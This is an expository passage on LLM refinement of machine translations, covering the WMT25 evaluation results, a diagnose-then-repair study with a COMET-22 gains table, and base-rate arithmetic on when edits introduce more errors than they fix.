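*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on six systems that three teams submitted for translations from English into six languages. The winner used the quality score to choose one of six models and had it translate the text again. The runner-up, from the company Phrase, used OpenAI models to improve fluency and ignored the marked errors. No other submission beat a simple baseline in which Gemma 3 27B edited the draft using automatic error marks. One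 of the systems that did not beat it stayed about as close to pure repair as a system can, by blanking out the marked words and having a model fill the gaps.

This poor result for targeted correction came from an unfair test. The main score did not penalise rewriting, and the organisers found that the improved translations often moved further from what human translators had written. The marks were also unreliable. In the same year's error-detection task, XCOMET-XL, the tool that supplied the baseline's marks, had an average overlap with human annotators of only 10% (character-level F1) for these six languages, while a second human annotator reached 24%. A refiner that corrected the passages XCOMET-XL marked would mostly change text that the annotators had accepted.

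In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) used a stronger model to find the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated product texts from Amazon, Claude Opus 4.5 listed each error's location, type and severity, and a separate model revised the translation. Each edit had to refer to a listed error. The table shows the gain on COMET-22, which compares a translation with a human one.

| Method | German | Chinese |
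|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 finds and corrects errors, with examples | +2.99 | +0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrects listed errors, standard error-marking prompt | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| The same, with detailed rules for finding and editing errors | +0.18 | +1.10 |
| The same, with detailed rules and examples | +3.54 | +3.04 |

The examples were similar source sentences with approved translations, which the program retrieved from the company's archive. Without them, a list of errors from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available, was almost useless in German. The examples probably showed the model which terms and phrasings the company considers correct, so that it could recognise departures from them. Examples had a weaker effect in *LangMark*, where they helped some models and misled others.

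Separating diagnosis from repair helped less than the examples did. In German, four of the seven models that worked from the list beat Claude Opus 4.5 working alone, and in Chinese six did. Even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, raised COMET-22 by 1.9 points in German and 3.3 in Chinese when working from the list. But its revisions scored slightly lower than the drafts on a second measure that uses no human translation, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with the company's wording. Neither score measures whether the edits stayed within the marked passages.

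Models still had difficulty deciding when to stop refining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported remaining errors in 32% of the German segments it had just corrected, while Claude 3.5 Haiku reported them in 5% of the same segments. WMT (2026) has since added a task on recognising error-free translations, a skill a refiner would need in order to leave a good draft alone.

### When do repairs outnumber new errors?

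The base-rate effect applies to words as well as to answers. Suppose 3 of every 100 words in a draft are wrong, and a refiner corrects 60% of them and rewrites 20% of the correct words. It removes 1.8 errors and rewrites about 19 correct words, so the text gets worse if more than about 9% of those rewrites introduce an error. In a draft with 15 wrong words per 100, the same refiner would remove 9 errors and rewrite 17 correct words, so the text would get worse only if more than half of those rewrites introduced an error.

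This helps explain why refinement improved the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B's poor translations but not its better ones. A limit of 9% is also strict by human standards. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, when translators changed a passage that was already correct, they introduced an error about a third of the time. The comparison is rough because a passage is longer than a word.

Refinement therefore improves a text overall if the draft has enough errors that fixing them outweighs the damage to correct passages, or if something prevents the model from changing those passages. The model also has to detect the errors. For bad grammar, its own estimate of which wording is probable is often enough, and a strict prompt or a vote can prevent most other changes. For errors of meaning, the clearest gains came when the model received information it did not already have or use, such as test results,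 approved translations or the outside feedback that corrected GPT-4's sentence about the mice. Prompting the model to correct only accuracy also helped, but it fixed only some of the errors.

Nobody has yet combined these methods in literary translation, where over-editing is heaviest. Goto and colleagues suggest that voting could work for correcting machine translations. To test this, professional translators could mark the errors in each draft before DeepSeek-V3 refines it eight times, and only the edits that recur would be kept. If those edits fell mainly on marked errors, voting would bring refinement closer to error correction. If they fell mostly on correct but unusual wording, the model's stylistic preferences would be as consistent as its corrections, and voting could not separate the two.
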